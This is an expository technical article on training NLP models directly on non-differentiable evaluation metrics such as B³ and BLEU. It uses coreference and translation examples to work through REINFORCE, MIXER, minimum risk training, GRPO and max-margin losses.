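# Training models directly on non-differentiable evaluation metrics: policy gradients, max-margin losses and the mismatch with test-time decoding

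## Metrics that give no gradient, and how a model picks its output

A system that translates sentences, summarises articles or matches pronouns to people builds each output from many small choices. Researchers judge such a system by an evaluation metric, a score computed on the whole finished output. They train its neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's many adjustable values, its parameters, to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each parameter. This works only if the loss responds smoothly to small changes in the parameters, and most evaluation metrics do not. Researchers therefore usually replace the metric with a surrogate loss that has usable gradients, and hope that minimising it will also improve the metric.

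The alternative is to train on the metric itself. This is hard in coreference resolution, for example, where the task is to find which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, because the metrics score whole groups of expressions while the models mostly make one link at a time.

### Coreference resolution as clustering

A mention is an expression, such as a name, pronoun or description, that refers to something. A coreference system has to find the mentions in a text and then sort them into clusters that refer to the same thing. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, illustrate this with a short passage about a bank executive. "Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she" refer to one person and form one cluster. "Megabucks Banking", "the company" and "Megabucks" form another. "Her pay" and "Lotsabucks", a rival firm, each form a cluster of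 one.

The most common design is the mention-ranking model, which goes through the mentions in order. At "she", it scores every earlier mention as a possible antecedent (the earlier expression that "she" refers back to) and also scores a dummy option meaning "no antecedent". If an earlier mention scores highest, the model links "she" to it. If the dummy scores highest, "she" starts a new cluster. The final clusters are the groups of mentions connected by chains of links.

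*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mention-Ranking Coreference Models* (Clark and Manning, 2016) trains a model that scores each pair of mentions using a network with three hidden layers. The network's inputs are vectors for the words in and around the two mentions, plus a few features such as the distance between them and whether their wording matches. A second network scores the dummy option. No score depends on the links the model has made elsewhere in the document, so the model makes each decision independently and cannot use the clusters it is building. Other designs can use them, but Jurafsky and Martin report that these have not brought large gains.

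### Scoring a clustering

Human annotators supply the correct clusters, known as the gold clusters, and a metric compares the system's clusters with them. The metric that matters most here is B³ (read "B-cubed"). It gives every mention two marks. The recall mark is the share of the mention's gold cluster that the system has put in the same cluster with it. The precision mark is the share of the mention's system cluster that really belongs with it. Averaging over mentions gives the formulas that Le and Titov (2017), in *Optimizing Differentiable Relaxations of Coreference Evaluation Metrics*, write in set notation, with G running over gold clusters and S over system clusters:

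$$R = \frac{\sum_G \sum_S |G \cap S|^2 / |G|}{\sum_G |G|} \qquad P = \frac{\sum_S \sum_G |G \cap S|^2 / |S|}{\sum_S |S|}$$

The overlap is squared because each of the |G ∩ S| shared mentions gets a score of |G ∩ S| divided by the cluster's size. Precision and recall are usually combined into F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

Suppose four mentions have gold clusters {a, b, c} and {d}, and a system outputs {a, b} and {c, d}. A mention's recall is the fraction of its gold cluster that appears in its output cluster. This is 2/3 for a and b, 1/3 for c and 1 for d, which averages to 0.667. Its precision is the fraction of its output cluster that belongs to its gold cluster. This is 1 for a and b and 1/2 for c and d, which averages to 0.75. F1 is 0.706.

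Two other metrics, MUC and CEAF, usually accompany B³. MUC counts the links needed to hold each cluster together. The gold cluster {a, b, c} needs two links, and the system above kept one of them, so recall is 1/2. The system's clusters contain two links, and one is correct, so precision is also 1/2. CEAF pairs each gold cluster with at most one system cluster, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity. In its common variant, CEAFe, the similarity of two clusters is twice their overlap divided by the sum of their sizes. Here {a, b, c} pairs with {a, b} at 0.8, and {d} pairs with {c, d} at 0.667. Recall is the total similarity divided by the number of gold clusters, and precision is the total divided by the number of system clusters. There are two of each, so both scores are 0.733.

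The CoNLL score, named after the conference whose shared tasks of 2011 and 2012 adopted it, is the plain average of the three F1 values. In the toy case, these values range from 0.5 to 0.733 and average 0.646. They also differ for real systems. *Scoring Coreference Partitions of Predicted Mentions* (Pradhan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) used a corrected program to rescore the best English system of the 2012 task, which got 70.5 on MUC, 57.6 on B³ and 53.9 on CEAFe, for an average of 60.7 (researchers usually report these scores out of 100). The three metrics reward somewhat different things. For example, MUC gives no credit for clusters of a single mention, as *Anaphora and Coreference Resolution* (Sukthanker, Poria and colleagues, 2018) points out.

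Other metrics serve the same purpose for generated text, and each gives a finished output a single score. BLEU, long the standard in translation, measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2, common in summarisation, is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that the output contains. Word error rate, used for speech recognition, is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the transcript into the reference, divided by the reference's length.

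### Why the metric has no useful gradient

In this example, the four mentions come in the order a, b, c, d, and the model has linked b to a. For c, it gives 1.0 to "no antecedent", 0.6 to b and 0.2 to a. "No antecedent" has the highest score, so c starts a new cluster. The model then links d to c, which gives the clustering above, with a B³ F1 of 0.706.

If training raises b's score from 0.6 to 0.7, or to 0.95, the clusters don't change, and neither does B³. When the score passes 1.0, c moves into the cluster of a and b, d moves with it, and F1 jumps to 0.769. The metric is a step function of the score. Its slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the step, and gradient descent can use neither. Le and Titov trace the problem to the formula, because the cluster sizes in B³ are counts of hard memberships, with each mention either in a cluster or out of it. BLEU and ROUGE have the same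 problem, since a phrase either occurs in the reference or does not.

A staircase would be tolerable if the metric were a sum of separate scores, one per decision. Training could then push each decision towards its own best option and ignore the rest. B³ is not such a sum, as the F1 values for the four combinations of c's and d's decisions show:

| | d starts a new cluster (correct) | d links to c (wrong) |
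|---|---|---|
| **c links to b (correct)** | 1.000 | 0.769 |
| **c starts a new cluster (wrong)** | 0.800 | 0.706 |

Linking c correctly adds 0.200 to the score if d is right but only 0.063 if d is wrong. A correct link can also lower the score. Suppose the gold clusters are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and the model joins d, e and f correctly but attaches d to c by mistake. F1 is 0.764 while c is separate from a and b. Adding the correct link from c to b merges all six mentions into one cluster, and F1 falls to 0.667.

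This is what Clark and Manning mean when they write that the usefulness of a decision is unknown until all the others have been made. Wrongly merging two clusters of ten mentions also does far more damage than wrongly merging two single mentions. The independence of links in the model helps a little, because one can change a single link, hold the others fixed and recompute the metric. Reward rescaling, one of the methods they tested, depends on this. But the result holds only for the current state of the other links.

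### From scores to an output

Most ways round these obstacles begin by turning scores into probabilities. The standard tool is the softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{s(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s(c')}}$$

The scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 become probabilities of 0.47 for "no antecedent", 0.32 for b and 0.21 for a. A small change in one score changes these probabilities slightly but usually leaves the top-scoring choice the same.

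A model can use its probabilities to choose an output by sampling or by greedy decoding. Sampling draws an option at random according to its probability, so c would start a new cluster in about 47 runs out of 100. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, as mention-ranking models do at test time. Lowering the temperature, a constant that divides every score before the softmax (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Large Language Models*), brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the leading option in the example rises from 0.47 to 0.61. At 0.1 it reaches 0.98, so sampling and greedy decoding seldom differ.

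When decisions are independent, greedy decoding also finds the most probable complete output. The probability of a sequence of links is the product of the probabilities of the individual links, so choosing the most probable link for each mention maximizes the product. This avoids a brute-force search, which would be impractical. The first mention has one option, the second has two, the third has three, and so on, so a document with ten mentions already allows 3,628,800 sequences of links.

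Different links can lead to the same clusters. In the example, c joins the right cluster whether it links to a or to b. Together these two links have a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.47 for the dummy option, which starts a new cluster. Greedy decoding still starts a new cluster, because neither link alone is more probable than the dummy option.

A model that generates text word by word may not output its most probable sequence, because each word it chooses changes the probabilities of the words that follow. Suppose a translation model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "a" 0.4, and that the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word at each step, starts with "the" and ends with a sequence of probability at most 0.30, while the best sequence starting with "a" has a probability of 0.36.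 Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) call this a search error in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. An exhaustive search would avoid it, but a vocabulary of about 10,000 words allows about 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, which is too many to check.

Beam search is the usual compromise. At each step it extends every partial output, keeps the k most probable, and at the end returns the most probable complete one. With k = 2 it would have kept both "the" and "a" in the example and found the better sequence. It can still miss the most probable output if the beginning of that output is too improbable to stay in the top k. Ranzato and colleagues put the typical gain at one or two BLEU points, for at least k times the computation.

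The choice of decoding method depends on the task. Beam search suits translation, where the source sentence leaves little freedom in the output. Large language models mostly sample, because greedy decoding tends to give generic and repetitive text. They usually sample with some adjustment, such as a lower temperature, because unadjusted sampling picks odd words too often. A model's score therefore depends on the decoder too, and the same probabilities can lead to a good score with one decoder and a poor score with another.

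### Likelihood training and its two gaps

The standard surrogate loss ignores the metric and asks only that the correct output be probable. For text, training minimises the negative log-probability of each reference word given the words before it, a quantity also known as the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Coreference needs a small change, since annotators mark clusters and not links. In the bank passage "she" has three correct antecedents, and nothing in the annotation favours one of them. The usual loss gives credit for all of them by summing their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

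$$L = -\sum_i \log \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{correct}(i)} p_i(c)$$

Both losses are smooth and split into a sum over decisions, so they avoid the two obstacles. Likelihood training is therefore stable and takes little compute, but it leaves two gaps.

One problem is that the loss and the metric can rank models differently, as mention c shows. Its correct antecedents share a probability of 0.53, for a loss of 0.64. Suppose a second model gives 0.50 to b, 0.02 to a and 0.48 to "no antecedent". Its loss is slightly worse, at 0.65, but its greedy output for c is correct and the first model's is wrong. Cross-entropy also doesn't account for how much a mistake matters. At the same probabilities, a missed link that splits a large cluster in two adds as much to the loss as a missed link between two stray mentions, but the two mistakes have very different effects on B³.

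The other gap is in the model's input. In training, a text generator gets the reference words as its history at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time, its history is its own output. After one wrong word, it has to continue a kind of text that never occurred in its training, which makes further errors more likely. Ranzato and colleagues named this exposure bias. A mention-ranking model with independent decisions does not have this problem, because no earlier decision feeds into a later one. Coreference is therefore a fairly clean test of the first gap alone, and results may not carry over between coreference and translation.

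Data as Demonstrator, a method Ranzato and colleagues used as a baseline, addresses exposure bias without training on the metric. It sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training, and does so more often as training goes on. However, the target at each step stays the same. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again. With greedy decoding, the method raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.12 on German-to-English translation and from 27.8 to 28.16 on image captioning, but lowered ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 12.18 on summarisation. Exposure bias probably accounts for some of the loss in quality on translation, but reducing it this way does not address the mismatch between loss and metric.

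### Costs set by hand

The older remedy for coreference was to weight the loss by type of error. A "false new" error starts a new cluster for a mention that has an antecedent, a "false anaphor" error links a mention that has none, and a "wrong link" error joins a mention to the wrong antecedent. Researchers gave each of these three types a penalty and tuned the penalties until the model scored well on the metric.

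Le and Titov's baseline uses this mechanism in a likelihood loss. During training, it multiplies the probability of each wrong option by e raised to the cost of that error, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The costs, taken from earlier work, were 3 for false new, 1 for wrong link and 0.1 for false anaphor. This raises the probability of an unwarranted new cluster about twentyfold relative to the correct options, so the model has to assign that option a much lower probability to achieve a low loss. This biases the model towards making links.

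Clark and Manning tuned the penalties in a different, max-margin loss. They fixed the penalty for a wrong link at 1.0 and searched for the false new and false anaphor penalties between 0.1 and 1.5 in steps of 0.1, a grid of 225 settings. They repeatedly tested the neighbours of the best setting found so far, instead of trying all 225, and stopped when none beat it. The search ended at 0.8 for false new and 0.4 for false anaphor in English, and at 0.8 and 0.5 in Chinese. Each trial required training another model, and they judged that the resulting loss at best correlates with the metric.

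The penalties also do not carry over from one loss to another. A false new error has a penalty of 3 in one loss and 0.8 in the other, and a new language or dataset may need another search. A more basic limit is that each type of error has the same penalty everywhere. No single penalty fits all three of the small examples above, where starting a new cluster for c was always a false new error but lowered F1 by 0.200 in one case, lowered it by 0.063 in another and raised it by 0.097 in the third.

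Three approaches use the metric itself instead of these hand-set numbers. Policy gradients maximise the expected reward, which is the average metric score over outputs sampled from the model. This average changes smoothly with the model's parameters because the output probabilities do. Max-margin losses with reward rescaling penalise a wrong top choice in proportion to how much it lowers the metric score. Relaxations replace the hard memberships inside the metric with probabilities, which makes the metric itself differentiable.

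## Maximising the expected metric with policy gradients

Policy gradients require only a metric's value for a finished output, which serves as the reward. The metric doesn't have to be differentiable, so in principle it can be B³, BLEU, a human rating or the result of running a program. There is also no need to search for a penalty for each type of error. The model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes, so the method addresses exposure bias as well as the mismatch between loss and metric.

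Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, tested the idea by adapting a French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings to news commentary and to TED talks, without showing it reference translations from either. For each French sentence, the model sampled one translation and received one score, computed with a sentence-level variant of BLEU. BLEU rose from 27.20 to 31.28 on news commentary and from 24.35 to 30.24 on the talks. Ordinary likelihood training on the news references reached 33.31, so on news commentary the scores alone gave about two thirds of the gain from full references.

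### The gradient of an average

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, y ranges over all possible outputs, and R(y) is the reward for y. Each R(y) is fixed, so only the probabilities depend on θ.

In the four-mention example, suppose d links to c. B³ is then 0.706 if c starts a new cluster (probability 0.47) and 0.769 if c links to a or b (probability 0.53), so the expected reward is 0.7393. This expected reward changes smoothly with the scores, whereas the B³ of the greedy output changes only in jumps. Raising b's score from 0.6 to 0.7 leaves the greedy output and its B³ unchanged but increases the expected reward to 0.7403.

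Differentiating J gives a sum of R(y)∇p(y) over all outputs, which is far too long to compute. Sampling cannot estimate it directly either, because the sum is not an average weighted by the model's probabilities. The way out is the identity ∇log p = ∇p / p, which allows p∇log p to replace ∇p:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

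The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs. To estimate it, one samples an output, scores it, and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by the score. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. The metric is only a multiplier, so the method still works when the metric has flat parts and jumps.

For text, log p(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words, which likelihood training already computes. Ranzato and colleagues point out that, for each sampled word, the REINFORCE update equals the likelihood update with that word as the target, multiplied by the reward. In effect, the model is trained on its own samples, with more weight on those that receive higher rewards.

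### Variance and baselines

The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be badly wrong. In the example, the true derivative of J with respect to the score of "no antecedent" is −0.016, so training should lower that score slightly. One sample gives +0.373 if c starts a new cluster and −0.363 if c links to a or b. Both values are more than twenty times too large, and the sign is wrong nearly half the time. This happens because both rewards are positive, so the update raises the score of whichever option was sampled. The only useful signal is the small difference between the two rewards, 0.706 and 0.769, and it takes a great many samples to detect.

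Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes most of this noise. With the expected reward of 0.739 as the baseline, the same two samples give −0.018 and −0.014, which now have the right sign and are nearly the right size.

The subtraction does not bias the estimate, by a short proof that Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) give in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. For any baseline b that does not depend on the sampled output,

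$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so a change in θ that raises some must lower others by the same total. A constant reward therefore contributes nothing to the gradient on average.

A poorly chosen baseline can still make the estimate noisier. If X is the original estimate and Y the term subtracted from it, the new variance is Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y), so the subtraction reduces variance only when 2Cov(X, Y) is greater than Var(Y). Kreutzer and colleagues used the running average of past rewards as the baseline in the translation results above. Without it, the same models scored 30.09 instead of 31.28 on news commentary, and 28.54 instead of 30.24 on the talks.

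### Why training starts from a likelihood-trained model

No baseline helps when every sample gets the same reward. A generator with random parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words produces gibberish that almost never shares a four-word sequence with the reference. The samples' BLEU scores are therefore zero or close to it, and the reward doesn't distinguish one bad sentence from another.

Ranzato and colleagues describe the problem in terms of perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity is near 10,000 for an untrained model and about 50 for a good model trained on one of their datasets. They never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random start. The translation experiments discussed here all begin with likelihood training and use the reward afterwards.

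Kreutzer and colleagues used no references from the new domains, but they started from a model trained on 1.6 million translated sentence pairs, which weakens the claim that training needs only a score. The result also depends on that starting model, because REINFORCE can only reinforce outputs that the model samples, and a trained model mostly samples outputs to which it already assigns high probability.

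### Scoring every alternative for one mention

Coreference allows a much better estimate than a single sample, because the links are independent. Clark and Manning use this in their version of REINFORCE. They sample a link for every mention in the document, then go through the mentions one at a time. For mention i they hold the other sampled links fixed, try every available option, and compute B³ for each resulting clustering. The estimate is

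$$\nabla J \approx \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{a' \in A_i} \nabla p_\theta(a')\,\big(R(a_1, \ldots, a', \ldots, a_T) - b_i\big)$$

where T is the number of mentions, $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the sampled links, $A_i$ is the set of options for mention i, and a′ takes the place of $a_i$. Clark and Manning set the baseline $b_i$ to the expected reward over the options for mention i. In this formula it actually makes no difference, since the gradients of the option probabilities sum to zero and any constant drops out. The lower variance comes from replacing one sampled option by an exact sum over all of them.

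The remaining noise comes from the other links. In the example, if d has linked to c, the formula gives −0.016 for the score of "no antecedent". If d has started a new cluster, the formula gives −0.050, because c's decision then matters more. A single-sample estimate without a baseline ranges from −0.47 to +0.42 over the same cases.

This estimator needs more calls to the metric. A document with ten mentions has 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 options in all, so each sampled set of links needs at most 55 evaluations of B³. That is far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible sequences, but the number grows with the square of the document's length, so the metric's speed starts to matter. Clark and Manning left CEAF out of the reward because it is slow to compute, and MUC because it treats all errors equally. Any metric can be the reward in principle, but they trained on only B³, one of the three metrics they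 used to evaluate the system. Even with the better estimator, REINFORCE only slightly outscored their hand-tuned loss.

A word-by-word generator has no such shortcut. Replacing the third word of a sentence changes the probabilities of every later word, so the model would have to generate the rest of the sentence again to score the alternative properly. With a 10,000-word vocabulary and ten positions, that means about 100,000 new continuations for one training sentence.

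Ranzato and colleagues therefore sample a single sentence and give every word in it the same reward. Their baseline is a small linear model that predicts the final score from the network's internal state before each word. The prediction depends only on earlier words, not on the word whose gradient it adjusts, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. But when a good sentence contains one bad word, training still reinforces that word, and only other samples can correct this.

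### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues combined REINFORCE with likelihood training in a method called Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce, or MIXER. It hands each sentence over from one loss to the other gradually, starting at the end:

1. The model trains on likelihood alone for 20 passes through the data (25 for translation).
2. For the next five passes, likelihood still governs all but the last two words of each sentence (three for translation). The model samples those last words itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the whole sentence.
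3. Every five passes, REINFORCE takes over another two or three words, until it covers the entire sentence.

Early in this schedule the model explores only a few words after a correct beginning, so its samples earn varied and mostly non-zero rewards. By the end it writes whole sentences on its own, as it will at test time. A mixed loss without this gradual shift also failed to get training started from random parameters.

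The tasks were writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, translating subtitles of TED talks from German to English, and captioning photographs. ROUGE-2 was the reward for headlines and BLEU for the other two. With greedy decoding, MIXER scored 16.22 on headlines, 20.73 on translation and 29.16 on captions, beating likelihood training by 3.21, 2.99 and 1.36 points. On two of the three tasks, greedy MIXER also beat the other methods when they used beam search.

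Not all of this gain comes from training on the metric. On translation, Data as Demonstrator gained 2.38 points by feeding the model its own words, without using the metric in the loss, and MIXER added only 0.61 more. Headline generation gives stronger evidence for training on the metric, because Data as Demonstrator lowered the score there.

The choice of reward also matters. A headline-generation model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 from likelihood training, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.32. The BLEU-trained model scored 15.1 on ROUGE-2, compared with 16.22 for the model trained on ROUGE-2. MIXER improves the metric it trains on, but other metrics may improve less or even fall.

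### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, replace the single sample with many. For each source sentence their method samples up to 100 translations, removes duplicates and adds the reference translation. It then treats this small set S as if it contained every possible translation, and spreads the probability over it:

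$$Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y')^{\alpha}}$$

The loss is the negative of the expected sentence-level BLEU of a translation drawn from Q. With only about 100 candidates, this expectation can be computed exactly and differentiated.

The exponent α controls how evenly Q spreads its weight. Sentence probabilities are products of many word probabilities and can differ by huge factors, so with α = 1 a single candidate might get nearly all the weight. Shen and colleagues chose α = 0.005, which gives a translation a million times more probable than another only 7% more weight. Raising α to 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically on the validation data, and reducing it to 0.0001 also gave worse scores than 0.005.

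Starting from a likelihood-trained model, the method gained up to 7.20 BLEU points on Chinese-to-English translation (33.73 to 40.93 on one test set). The gains were much smaller from English to French (29.88 to 31.30) and from English to German (16.45 to 18.02), so the 7.20-point gain is a poor guide to what the method usually gives. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese-to-English gains were larger because the Chinese data had four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese is further from English than French and German are.

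Shen and colleagues also tried other metrics as the cost, including translation edit rate (TER), which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. Training on BLEU gave a better TER (53.48, where lower is better) than training on TER itself (53.83). They suspect a mismatch in scale, because the loss is computed on single sentences while the final evaluation is computed on the whole test set. More generally, training on a metric often means training on a sentence-level approximation of it.

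Minimum risk training looks like a more thorough way of maximising expected reward, but Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved that it maximises something else. Their counterexample has three outputs and one parameter θ between 0 and 0.5:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | θ | 1 |
| Worst | 2θ² | 0 |
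| Middling | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

Raising θ makes both the best and the worst outputs more likely. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which peaks at θ = 0.25. Minimum risk training with samples of two outputs and α = 1 settles at about 0.295 instead, no matter how small the learning steps are, a bias that REINFORCE does not have.

The error comes from renormalising within the sample. An output can gain weight in Q only if other sampled outputs lose it, whereas in the real distribution it can also take probability from outputs outside the sample. The effect is small in this example, where the expected reward is 0.5605 at the point where training stops and 0.5625 at the best point. The proof shows that the method lacks a guarantee, but not how much the bias harms real translation.

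There are also reasons to expect the method to work in spite of the proof. Differentiating the expected reward under Q gives

$$\nabla \sum_{y \in S} Q(y) R(y) = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(R(y) - \bar{R}_Q\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)$$

where $\bar{R}_Q$ is the average reward under Q. This is a REINFORCE update with a built-in baseline, so the method compares candidates for the same sentence and raises only those that beat the average. Choshen and colleagues add that a small α gives improbable candidates more weight than REINFORCE does, which may speed up learning when a good translation is still unlikely.

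A small α also shrinks the bias in their example, because as α approaches zero the weights become equal and the point where training stops moves back towards 0.25. With α = 0.005, uneven weights are probably a minor problem. But removing duplicates and inserting the reference still change the average, and the reference may be unlike anything the model would write. Choshen and colleagues also argue that some of the gains from reinforcement learning in translation may come from a sharper distribution rather than the reward.

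### Groups of answers to the same prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard way to train large language models on problems with checkable answers, is based on the same comparison within a set of samples. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and made it widely known with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual kinds of check: matching a final answer against a known solution, running generated code against tests, and testing whether the output follows a required format. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so it is not differentiable.

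Earlier training of language models mostly relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns its baseline with a second network, the critic. The critic does the job of Ranzato and colleagues' linear model, but it is often about as large as the language model itself. GRPO drops it. For each prompt it samples a group of G answers, scores them, and computes for each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

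If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The full objective, in the form that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses, is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

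The ratio $\rho_i$ is the current probability of answer i divided by its probability when the model sampled it. It lets training reuse one batch of answers for several updates. Clipping zeroes an answer's policy gradient once its ratio passes 1 ± ε in the direction the advantage favours, and the last term penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy. At the first update every ratio is 1, so apart from the penalty the gradient is the average of $A_i \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i)$, which is REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline, divided by the group's standard deviation.

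Before the division, subtracting the group mean gives a gradient that is slightly too short but points the right way on average. A baseline must not depend on the sampled output, and the group mean does, because it includes each answer's own reward. But subtracting it gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other answers, which is a valid baseline. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that with large enough groups the method performs as well as one with access to a perfect critic.

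Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, identify this step as what separates GRPO from related methods, which use baselines such as the mean reward of the other answers or the reward of the model's greedy answer. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division multiplies a prompt's average gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 7 at 2% or 98%, so GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. For a single prompt, this changes only the size of the step. But all prompts share the same parameters, so it also changes how much each prompt influences the update when their gradients conflict. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximises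 a transformed version of the expected reward, which means that, like minimum risk training, it departs from the objective that motivates it.

GRPO also assigns credit as coarsely as the single-sample estimate does. Mishra and colleagues show that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution reinforces its filler and detours as much as the step that solved the problem. Clark and Manning's estimator could credit each link separately only because the links were independent, whereas the steps of a written solution depend on one another.

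When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only through the penalty term. As the work on search agents notes, this holds no matter how many of the answers were wrong. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, for the same reason that an untrained translation model learns nothing from a BLEU score of zero.

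## Penalising the wrong top choice with max-margin losses

A mention-ranking model outputs only the highest-scoring option for each mention, so the other scores have no effect on the metric. The case for max-margin training is that raising the right option's score gains nothing once it ranks first, so training should focus on any wrong option that ranks first in its place.

Policy gradients adjust the scores of more options than max-margin losses do. In the running example, c belongs with a and b, and the model scores "no antecedent" at 1.0, b at 0.6 and a at 0.2. The policy gradient raises the scores of both correct options, and 40% of the total increase goes to a, although only one of them needs to score highest and b is much closer. A max-margin loss raises b's score, lowers that of "no antecedent" and does not change a's score.

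A max-margin loss also stops changing the scores once the best correct option leads every wrong one by the margin. Suppose training raises b to 1.3 and lowers "no antecedent" to 0.3. Greedy decoding now links c correctly, and a loss with a margin of 1 is zero. The two correct options have a combined probability of 0.78, so likelihood training would still have a loss of 0.24 and would keep adjusting the scores. Clark and Manning argue on similar grounds that REINFORCE is poorly suited to a ranking task.

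### From two labels to many outputs

The idea comes from the support vector machine, a classifier for two labels, +1 and −1. The classifier computes a number g(x) for each input x and predicts its sign. Its loss, the hinge, is

$$L = \max\big(0,\ 1 - y\,g(x)\big)$$

where y is the correct label. If y is +1, a score of −0.5 gives a loss of 1.5. A score of 0.3 gives 0.7, even though the prediction is right, because it is right by less than the required margin. From 1 upwards the loss is zero. A wrong prediction always has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is an upper bound on the error rate.

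A translation or a clustering has a vast number of wrong alternatives, and some are much worse than others. The structured hinge requires the correct output y to outscore each alternative y′ by a margin equal to the cost of y′, written Δ(y′):

$$L = \max_{y'} \big[\Delta(y') + s(y') - s(y)\big]$$

The maximum includes y itself, whose cost is zero, so the loss never falls below zero. The loss is still an upper bound on the cost, because if a wrong output has the top score, its score s(y′) is at least s(y), and the loss is at least the cost of that output. Zero loss therefore means zero cost. When no model can reach zero loss, the bound may be loose, and Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022) prove in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that minimising the hinge loss then often fails to minimise the cost.

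Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, call this version margin rescaling and compare it with slack rescaling. Slack rescaling asks for the same margin of 1 over every alternative and multiplies any violation by the cost:

$$L = \max_{y'} \Delta(y')\,\big(1 + s(y') - s(y)\big)$$

Margin rescaling and slack rescaling can pick different wrong outputs to train on. Suppose one wrong output has a cost of 5 and scores 3 points below the correct one, while another has a cost of 0.5 and scores 0.2 below. Margin rescaling gives them violations of 2 and 0.3, so it trains on the first, which the model was unlikely to output. Under slack rescaling, the first violates nothing and the second gives a loss of 0.4. Tsochantaridis and colleagues consider this an advantage of slack rescaling. They also point out that changing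 the units of the cost only rescales its loss, whereas under margin rescaling, doubling every cost also doubles the score gaps the model has to reach.

Slack rescaling makes the worst violation harder to find when there are many possible outputs. Margin rescaling adds the cost to the score, so if the cost is a sum over parts of the output, the usual decoding algorithm can often find the worst violation. Slack rescaling multiplies by the cost instead, so that algorithm no longer works. This doesn't matter for a single mention, because a program can try every option.

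### Fixed costs in coreference

Wiseman, Rush and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Anaphoricity and Antecedent Ranking Features for Coreference Resolution*, applied slack rescaling to mention ranking. Their loss, apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, is

$$L = \sum_i \max_{c}\ \Delta(c, i)\,\big(1 + s(c, i) - s(t_i, i)\big)$$

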